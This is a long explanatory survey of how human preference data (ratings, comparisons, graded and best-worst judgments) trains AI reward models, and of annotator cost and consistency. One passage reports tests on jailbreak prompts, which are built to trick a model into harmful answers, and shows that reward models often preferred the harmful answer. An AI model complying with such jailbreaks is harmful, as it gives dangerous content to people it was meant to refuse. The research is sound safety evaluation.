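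To trust the average, a developer has to assume that a point from one person means as much as a point from another. Under that assumption, the minority loses 40 × 5 = 200 points if A wins, while the majority gains 60 × 1 = 60. People may use the scale differently, but that would change the result only if each of the majority's points were worth more than 3⅓ of the minority's.

Majority rule doesn't need a shared scale, but it counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. Someone who thinks A is better for the group as a whole must assume that the two sides care roughly equally, which isn't true if we take the scores at face value. Someone can also defend A on the principle that everyone gets one vote, however strongly they feel. A practical argument for one vote each is that people can exaggerate their scores. If the 60 who prefer A knew that the developer averages scores, they could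 give A a 7 and B a 1, and A would win by 4.6 to 3.0.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who needed the information.

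### Pooled comparisons from people who differ

In the chatbot example, a customer's income affects their choices, but the reward model never receives it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. They prove that when people with different preferences compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Regression on people's true utilities instead ranks responses by their average utility.

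The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two responses, but it may not be when there are three. Suppose the example also had a response C, which the 60 score 2 and the 40 score 3.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards now put B first, about 0.3 above A. They predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Everyone's preference between A and B is the same as before, and nobody ranks C first. What a reward model learns about two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included.

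B also has the higher average score, but comparisons can't guarantee this agreement. If the 40 had given A a 5 instead of a 1 in the original pair, they would still have chosen B. The comparisons would be identical, but A would have the higher average, 5.6 to 5.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of the averages when disagreement works like ordinary noise and is equally large for every response. The two are most likely to differ when a few responses, such as the advice about grants, matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others.

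Borda count usually gives less weight to extreme opinions than an average does. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

If each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, comparisons contain some information about the intensity of preferences, because someone with a strong preference chooses consistently and someone with a weak one wavers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this information isn't enough to reliably maximize average utility. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and use *β* for how closely choices follow them. At *β* = 5, a person chooses the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each person makes one comparison, every training method has some population in which it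 reaches at most about 40% of the best achievable average utility. This is because *σ* flattens out, so once someone is nearly certain to choose B, caring even more adds almost nothing to B's share of the votes.

These are worst cases, and outcomes for ordinary populations may be much better. Still, the choice of method affects how bad the worst case gets. Developers usually keep a model close to its starting version during training, and under that constraint the guarantee for standard RLHF can worsen exponentially as *β* rises. The guarantee for Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other allowed mixture beats in head-to-head votes, worsens only in proportion to *β*. Gölz and colleagues also point out that many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant, but this is impossible when everyone's answers are pooled without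 recording who gave them.

The same thing happens when a developer pools judgments made under different instructions. In a public Anthropic dataset, annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

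| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that return a range of possible values for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that the data contain conflicting judgments. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, one of these models scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. This cautious way of handling disagreement suits safety better than taste, because a joke that only half of readers love would score badly.

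### Both objectives on the same responses

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so a difference between reward models trained on the two formats may come from the prompts or the annotators rather than the format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* was an early attempt to remove that problem by having annotators give the same responses both scores and graded comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each format and tested both models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

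HelpSteer2-Preference compares three versions of the Bradley-Terry objective. The plain version ignores how much better the chosen response was. The margin version subtracts the preference strength *m* (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better) from the gap between the two responses' rewards before applying *σ*, which pushes the model towards larger gaps for stronger preferences. The scaled version multiplies the whole penalty by *m*, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data.

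| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on the comparisons | 93.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings converted to comparisons | 92.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the objective uses everything annotators recorded. They also think ratings and comparisons complement each other, because real comparisons improved the regression model and ratings converted to comparisons didn't. Both conclusions rest on small differences. For each method, the team tried several learning rates and reported the version that scored best on RewardBench, so a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. The annotators also compared the responses after rating them, which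 probably made the ratings and comparisons more alike than if separate annotators had produced them. And RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so it doesn't measure whether the model can tell if either is good. Bansal and colleagues had already found that one format's apparent advantage can disappear when the test changes.

The evidence against converting ratings into comparisons is stronger when a language model is trained directly on the data. With direct preference optimisation, a model trained on real comparisons scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chatbot answers, and one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6.

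In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues called the RewardBench benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, which by 2025 scored above 95%. It also contained unintended clues to the right answer, such as different layouts for right and wrong maths answers. On the harder RM-Bench, the 2024 team's best model scored only 70.7%. A newer language model trained on the 2024 comparisons reached 77.3%, and one trained on part of the new dataset reached 82.4%. A model that writes a critique before giving a score reached 85.5% when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. Newer models, better data and written reasoning thus made a much larger difference than the format had in 2024. The team kept the scaled objective but didn't repeat the test of ratings against comparisons.

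The scaled objective also gives more weight to people with strong preferences. Suppose the 60 people in the earlier example call A slightly better and the 40 call B much better. If every answer enters training separately, A gets 60 × 1 = 60 and B gets 40 × 3 = 120, so the model learns to favour B. The team averaged only the three most similar answers, and did so again for the 2025 dataset, which can undo this effect. If three of five annotators call A slightly better and two call B much better, this method drops the two as outliers and the dataset records a slight preference for A. This kind of cleaning raised the RewardBench score, but it can delete the strong minority preferences that graded answers could have captured.

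### Ties and grades as probabilities

Developers have often collected graded answers and then ignored most of the grades. Llama 3's annotators used four levels of preference, but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta's team merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues show how to use all the answers, including ties. They turn each one into a number *Z* between 0 and 1 and train the model to reduce

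−*Z* log *σ*(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*) − (1 − *Z*) log *σ*(*r<sub>B</sub>* − *r<sub>A</sub>*).

When *Z* is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. A tie has a *Z* of 0.5 and pulls the two rewards together. "A is slightly better" has a *Z* of 0.75 and pulls A's reward minus B's towards log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1.

The method assumes that the average *Z* for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A, whichever scale annotators use. If 80% prefer A and ties are allowed, the assumption holds when 60% of annotators choose A (*Z* = 1) and 40% declare a tie (*Z* = 0.5), since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, adding finer options to a choice between A and B leaves the ideal reward model unchanged but makes a model trained on limited data less likely to fit the noise that forced choices add.

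In the experiments, reward models trained on five levels of preference did better than models trained on plain choices, on both familiar and new kinds of data. With the total number of examples fixed, replacing some of the clear preferences with ties also helped, up to a point. One of the feedback systems tested supplied the population's exact preference probability, which no human annotator knows, so the experiments are better evidence about the objective than about whether people's answers satisfy the assumption.

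There are reasons to think they often won't. The 2025 conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives "slightly better" a value of 60% instead of 75%, which would shrink the target gap from 1.1 to 0.4. An annotator's answer doesn't show which value is right. More importantly, *Z* is how many people prefer A, while annotators who say "slightly better" usually mean that the difference is small. For example, everyone might agree that fixing a comma makes a response slightly better.

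In the example with 100 people, the 60 who slightly prefer A would contribute 0.75 each and the 40 who strongly prefer B would contribute 0. The average is 0.45, so the model would score B higher, although 60% of people prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a fixed meaning, but it also asks annotators to estimate other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. An annotator who strongly prefers B but correctly guesses that most people prefer A would have to record a preference for A.

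## What each format costs and how to combine them

Which format a developer can use also depends on how long each judgment takes, how many judgments a set of responses needs, and how much the developer learns from an hour of annotation. A format can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, a single comparison may take no longer than a rating, but comparing five responses in every possible pair takes ten judgments, while rating them takes five.

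### How long a judgment takes

According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, Munson and McIntyre estimated in 1979 that ranking values takes three times as long as rating them. They concluded that ratings lose little accuracy and can replace rankings.

Single comparisons seem to take much less time. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and others picked which of two items had the higher number. The times in the table are medians for a whole task. The errors are the share of pairs that workers put in the wrong order, after the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons.

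| Task | Time, scoring | Time, comparing | Errors, scoring | Errors, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 305 s | 84 s | 46% | 17% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 525 s | 144 s | 46% | 40% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 134 s | 66 s | 31% | 20% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 70 s | 31 s | 17% | 13% |
| Areas of circles | 181 s | 98 s | 18% | 6% |
| Relevance of search results | 185 s | 105 s | 27% | 22% |
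| Quality of advertising taglines | 342 s | 251 s | 31% | 29% |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

These times don't contradict the 1979 estimate, because ranking a list involves many comparisons. A full ranking of the 18 values in each of Rokeach's lists gives the order within 153 pairs. Ranking takes three times as long as a set of ratings, but that is a modest amount of time for so many pairs.

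Language-model responses differ from most of these items because they take time to read. Even with short texts, reading can cancel out the speed advantage of comparing. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate an image caption and 9.5 seconds to choose between two captions for the same image. The paper suggests that the choice itself was quicker but required twice as much reading.

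The length of the text affects annotation time far more than that. Bansal and colleagues paid workers $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons of responses about 50 words long. If all of that went on wages, the average judgment took about 33 seconds. Students in *EstLLM* (2026), a study of Estonian language models, took about six minutes to compare each pair of two-turn conversations on three criteria. In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators read a difficult question and two long responses, and each comparison took 419 seconds.

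When annotators spend most of their time reading, further questions about the same text can add little to the total. CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons, which raised the time per pair by only 9%, to 455 seconds. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair, so each one added less than four seconds, probably because they had already done much of the thinking to choose a response.

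Other ways of asking for reasons take much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to make each judgment, then another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to talk through their reasoning. Detailed rubrics are slow too. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took more than twice as long to score one answer against a rubric as to compare two answers, though a single overall rating might have been as quick as a comparison. The paper values the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment.

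### How many judgments five responses need

Rating *n* responses takes *n* judgments, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For five responses, the choices are as follows.

| Method | Questions | Responses shown in total | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response | 5 | 5 | Up to 10, depending on ties |
| Compare every pair | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Pick the best and worst | 1 | 5 | 7 |
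| Pick the best and worst, then do the same with the other three | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The third column often matters more than the second. If ten annotators each compare one pair, they read 20 responses in total. One annotator who compares all ten pairs in a row can read each response once and remember it.

The number of pairs grows quickly as the list gets longer. *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008) asked people to compare ten types of value in pairs, which took 45 questions. The 13 qualities in the 1980 survey of parents would have needed 78.

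Developers don't have to collect every pair. If an annotator's preferences are consistent, seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank five responses, though the developer then can't detect cycles. With many items, the choice of pairs also affects how accurate the estimates are. Shah and colleagues prove a bound on total squared error that grows with the cube of the number of items when a single comparison links two groups of items, but only with the square when the comparisons connect the items evenly. An evenly connected design can work with a few comparisons per item.

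For AI annotators, the number of requests largely determines the price. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, each asked in both orders. Each request cost about 0.6 cents in either format. A prompt with five responses needs five requests for ratings, or about 3 cents, and 20 for comparisons (ten pairs, each in both orders), or about 13 cents.

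AI labels can now cost much less than human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each hate-speech label cost 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2 and 8.3 cents from a human. But the price depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most 0.25 cents per example for a model that researchers run themselves, and 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro. Labels from three crowdworkers cost 41 pence per example, so the most expensive AI labels weren't much cheaper. Neither study collected preferences, which usually require longer texts. Still, at the lower prices a developer could easily afford ten comparisons in both orders from an AI judge, while human reading time would remain expensive.

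### How much an hour reveals

In all seven tasks in the earlier table, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. For distances between cities, the converted scores were barely better than guesses. These results suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. If they did, scores would contain more information than comparisons, because a 6 and a 4 can be turned into a preference but the preference can't be turned back into the two scores.

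Noisy scores can still reveal more, because they show the size of a difference as well as its direction. A simple model shows how noisy they can be. Suppose the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, and the true gap between two responses is *g* in the same units. An annotator picks the better response with probability *Φ*(*g*), where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution and *φ* is the height of its bell curve. The statistical information that one comparison gives about the gap is

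*φ*(*g*)² / {*Φ*(*g*) [1 − *Φ*(*g*)]}.

If the difference between two scores has an error with standard deviation *k*, the two scores together provide 1/*k*² units of information. Doubling the information is as useful as doubling the number of judgments.

| True gap | Chance of picking the better response | Information in one comparison | Two scores reveal more if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
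| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 2.76 |

When two responses are almost equally good, the scores can be up to 25% noisier than the comparison and still give more information about the gap. When one is clearly better, they can be nearly three times as noisy, because almost everyone picks the same response and another vote adds little. If a comparison takes half as long as two scores, its information per hour doubles relative to theirs, and scores are more informative per hour on close pairs only if they are less noisy than comparisons. The model assumes that both formats measure the same quality, which the experiments on preference reversals give reason to doubt.

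Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for whole sets of items in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). With *m* scores spread evenly over *d* items, the average squared error per item is *d*/*m* times the variance of a single score. The error from comparisons is also proportional to *d*/*m*, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. They find that the choice depends only on how noisy each format is and how widely the items vary in quality.

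The theorem doesn't settle most practical cases, because its upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues instead recommend collecting a small sample in each format, on questions with known answers, and measuring the noise. A developer could do this for factual accuracy, but questions of warmth or tact have no known answers, so a sample can measure only how consistent annotators are.

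When Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers on three of the tasks, comparisons gave a more accurate order than scores on all three. Comparisons also had a smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers had rescaled all the estimates to a common range, so this test did not count the information scores give about how many mistakes a text contained.

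A faster judgment can also save less time than expected if more judgments are needed. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took an average of 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to compare two. Part of the difference may be because they gave two scores when rating, for beauty and for liking. For 1,000 paintings, the paper estimates 38 hours for five ratings each and 30 hours for the ten comparisons each that a model needed to perform comparably. Comparing would therefore save 60% of the time per judgment but only 21% overall. Agreement between people, measured by correlation, was also 30% lower for comparisons than for ratings.

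Asking annotators for more detail may be a better use of their time than changing the format. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each passage that annotators disliked, then trained on the improved versions. People preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain comparisons, by a margin that implies it would win about 73% of direct contests. The true advantage could be much smaller, since the confidence interval ran from almost no advantage to one well above the estimate. The preferred model also had an extra stage of training on the rewritten responses, so the annotators' feedback may not explain the whole gain.

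### Choosing before rating

An annotator who has already read several responses can compare and rate them in one sitting. One method is to pick the best and worst before rating the whole set. Suppose the tenant with the withheld deposit receives five responses. The annotator marks A as best and C as worst, then scores all five, perhaps giving A and B a 6, D a 5, E a 4 and C a 2. Choosing the best and worst prompts the annotator to look for differences, while the scores show how good each response is and allow a sincere tie between A and B. Another method is to rank the whole set before rating it.

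Survey researchers developed both methods to reduce non-differentiation on lists of personal values. People who choose or rank first spread their ratings more widely than people who only rate, on lists of 9 and 18 values and on scales from 1 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate, because tied ratings may be sincere. But when people mark the most and least important values first, their ratings also correlate more strongly with their other answers, so some of the added spread probably reflects real priorities. The evidence is less consistent for ranking first, which worked for college students in four Western countries but not for their parents.

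Annotators can also rate several responses side by side without first choosing between them. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators, who marked errors in Japanese translations of English texts and scored each translation from 0% to 100%.

| | One translation at a time | Three side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 77.8 s | 53.7 s |
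| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Average difference between two annotators' scores | 20.0 points | 17.0 points |
| Average difference when one annotator scored twice | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Average score of the best translation system | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Average score of the worst | 58.0 | 64.5 |

Scoring three translations at once took 31% less time than scoring them separately, largely because annotators read the source text once instead of three times. They also marked fewer errors, so part of the saving may come from less thorough checking. Different annotators agreed more closely, but individuals were no more consistent with themselves. Showing four translations was slower than showing three.

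The scores also rose, especially for the weakest system. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation tended to score slightly but consistently lower when a stronger one was on the screen. A developer who collects some scores separately and others side by side therefore shouldn't treat them as if they were on the same scale.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling turns many small choices into a score for each item. Annotators see sets of about four items and pick the best and worst in each. Every item appears in several sets, alongside different competitors, and its score is

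(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

A response that appears in eight sets and is picked as best in four and worst in one scores (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375. This score depends on which other responses were in those sets. Picking the best and worst of four responses gives the order within five of the six pairs, according to *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025).

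The method works for values as well as texts. Soutar (2021) gives an example in which people pick the most and least important values that guide their lives, with the acknowledgment that more than one may be important. Lee, Soutar and Louviere propose the method in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* as a replacement for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey of basic values.

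AI researchers use best-worst scaling to place items on a fine scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 judgments of which of four sentences praised the user most and least intensely. *UtilityBench* (2026) had AI judges pick, from four tasks at a time, the ones where a mistake would do the most and least harm. Its dataset covers 15,000 examples. Choices like these could supply some of the information about stakes that ordinary comparisons leave out, although an AI judge's view of what matters may differ from a user's.

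Best-worst scaling requires a lot of reading. If each of 1,000 responses appears in eight sets of four, annotators judge 2,000 sets, which takes 8,000 readings. Rating every response three times would take 3,000. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, developed a version with repeated rounds that ranked items robustly but was too expensive for large tasks. They used its results as a standard for testing cheaper ratings.

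### Scaled paired comparisons

Scaled paired comparisons, a form of graded comparison, can reduce the number of judgments needed. If A is 1 point better than B, and B is 3 points better than C, then A should be 4 points better than C, so four linked comparisons could place five responses. This only works if the annotator uses the grades consistently, and errors accumulate along the chain. If each comparison has an independent error of 1 point, the estimated gap between the first and last of the five responses has an error of 2 points. Comparing four of the responses with the fifth, instead of chaining them, reduces the largest error to 1.4 points.

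*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* shortens the task in another way, with planned missing data. Each person answers only some of the pairs, and the researchers use the whole sample to estimate the rest. The method still took longer than ratings, but it was more reliable and valid.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what else it could buy. Suppose a set of ratings has a reliability of 0.6. Doubling the number of comparable ratings would raise the reliability of their average to

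2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75,

so a format that takes twice as long should do better than 0.75. Validity is harder to buy with more ratings. Averaging removes random error, but it leaves in place a person's habit of marking everything as important.

### One budget, three designs

Suppose a developer has $3,000 and pays $15 an hour, the average rate in *Artificial Hivemind*. That buys 200 hours of annotation, before setting anything aside for repeated questions. Each prompt has five responses, and three annotators make every judgment. Suppose also annotators take 40 seconds to read a response, 10 seconds to score it or to choose between two, and 20 seconds to pick the best and worst of five.

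| Design | Time per judgment | Total judgments | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 50 s per response | 14,400 ratings | 960 |
| Comparisons of all ten pairs | 90 s per pair | 8,000 comparisons | 266 |
| Best and worst, then ratings | 270 s per set of five | 2,666 sets | 888 |

Separate ratings would cover the most prompts and show where all five responses were poor, but they would miss differences that annotators notice only when responses are side by side. The developer would also need annotators to rate enough of the same responses to tell whether low ratings came from a strict annotator or a batch of poor responses.

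Comparisons would show the order of the responses on each prompt and how divided the annotators were about each pair, but not whether the best response was good enough to use. They cover so few prompts because annotators reread the same responses in different pairs. If each annotator compared all ten pairs for a prompt in one sitting and remembered the responses, the budget would cover 800 prompts. But annotators might then settle on a ranking and base their remaining choices on it, so a lack of contradictions would be weaker evidence of careful judgment.

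If annotators chose the best and worst of five responses before rating them all, they would cover nearly as many prompts as they would by rating each response separately. The developer would get a score for every response and the order within at least seven of the ten pairs. But each score would depend partly on the other four responses. Annotators would also tend to give scores that fit the choices they had just made, so the developer couldn't treat agreement between scores and choices as independent confirmation.

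## Testing whether answers are considered judgments

Few preference datasets can show whether people would give the same answers again, because annotators rarely see an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the closest equivalent to repeated answers in two public rating datasets.

### Similar prompts, different scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and score the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that people couldn't see. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

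Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares texts by meaning to find similar prompts scored by the same person. They called two scores inconsistent if the difference was at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similarity required (1 is identical) | Pairs of scores | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix that uses the same similarity requirement reports 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper also reports an average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with the 683 pairs. If four-fifths of those pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by at least 58 points on average. The larger count may include different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM showed people up to four at once. A gap between those scores would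 be a preference, not an inconsistency. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses.

Stable opinions could also produce a rate of 20%. If someone's view never changes, but the slider lands around the intended spot with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, two scores for the same response will still differ by 15 points or more 20% of the time.

### The 44 repeated cases

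To study the clearest cases, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only those in which the prompt, response and model were the same. That left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They sorted these by type of content, quality of the response, pattern of scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
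| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The 57% doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers chose cases where the scores differed and don't report how many identical items received similar scores. They acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common each category is, and that other people might sort the borderline cases differently.

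All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the subjective or value-laden cases were. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they had used the type of content to help assign the category.

PRISM also didn't test stability over time. After the opening exchange, it showed people two responses from the same model together. A prompt like "Hello" can easily produce the same text twice, so in some of the 44 cases, someone may have scored two identical responses on one screen. In other cases, the preceding conversation may have differed, and "You're welcome!" can reasonably get a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

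### Prompts that differ only in wording

The 35.7% for PluriHarms counts some sensible distinctions as inconsistency. It comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in substance. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps about students. People scored the second prompt higher, as the researchers expected, by an average of 22.7 points. PluriHarms deliberately varied how harmful its prompts were, so similar wording could carry different risks.

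The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give better evidence. For these, 29.2% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

| What both prompts asked about | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
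| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Most people scored the Goldman Sachs prompts near zero, which left little room for their scores to differ. On the security prompts, many individuals gave very different scores, but the differences cancelled out in the average. They didn't cancel out on the reactor prompts, either because the wording pushed people in one direction or because people saw a difference in meaning that the researchers had dismissed. A reward model trained on many people's scores would average away the kind of variation seen on the security prompts but learn the kind seen on the reactor prompts.

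### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict on a prompt. For this they used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated or equivalent prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of their scores picked at random.

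Annotators with a low ratio are considered consistent. Those below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive.

An annotator can also have a high ratio because they score severe prompts much higher than mild ones. Suppose five prompts on one theme run from mild to severe. One annotator scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 16 and 800, so if both annotators' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second annotator's ratio is 50 times as high. The second annotator's average is also lower, at 50 rather than 97. People who score everything on a theme near the top have little room to vary, and this could produce much of the correlation.

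Filtering out inconsistent annotators probably flipped the majority verdict on about 11% of prompts, although the paper reports 18.6%. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each of 150 prompts and counted scores above 50 as votes that the prompt was harmful. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure seems to combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%.

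Removing half the annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. The abstract says filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points. But if two equal halves differ by 13.2 points, removing one moves the overall average by only 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models. Their study also can't show whether comparisons are steadier than ratings, since it has no comparison data.

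Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because different answers need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, but can still learn from an answer that depends on wording if the wording stays fixed. They add that averaging won't remove errors that lean in one direction. The reactor prompts give this last point some support, but the link between inconsistency and permissiveness gives it much less. They answer concerns about cost by arguing that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

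### An audit in five steps

Developers can't rely on tests of the finished reward model to reveal unstable answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in 10% of training pairs, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest. Annotators probably change their minds most often on pairs with small gaps, so developers need to check the answers directly.

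**Repeat items.** The first step is to show annotators some items again without their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that repeats can assess annotators better than checks against experts if careful annotators rarely contradict themselves. Repeats also avoid penalising annotators who sincerely disagree with the experts.

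If the gap between sessions is too short, people may remember their answers, but if it is too long, their views may change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. The share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal conversations, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal ones (20.2% to 19.0%). The views of annotators who use chatbots between sessions could change in similar ways, so a gap of one or two weeks seems safer than a month.

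The next step is to ask an equivalent question in different words. If 20% of answers change when the same question is repeated and 28% change when it is reworded, the new wording accounts for about 8 points. Without the first figure, a developer might attribute all 28 points to the wording. Writing equivalent questions is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "helpful" and "assist the user effectively" as a match, but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because the second adds a criterion. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous", which seems doubtful, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Asking a separate group whether the two versions mean the same thing would catch some of these problems.

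Reversing the order of the two responses in a comparison reveals position effects. For ratings, the developer can change which responses an annotator scores first, since an average response may look better after a terrible one. In both tests, the baseline is how often annotators change their answers when the items are repeated exactly.

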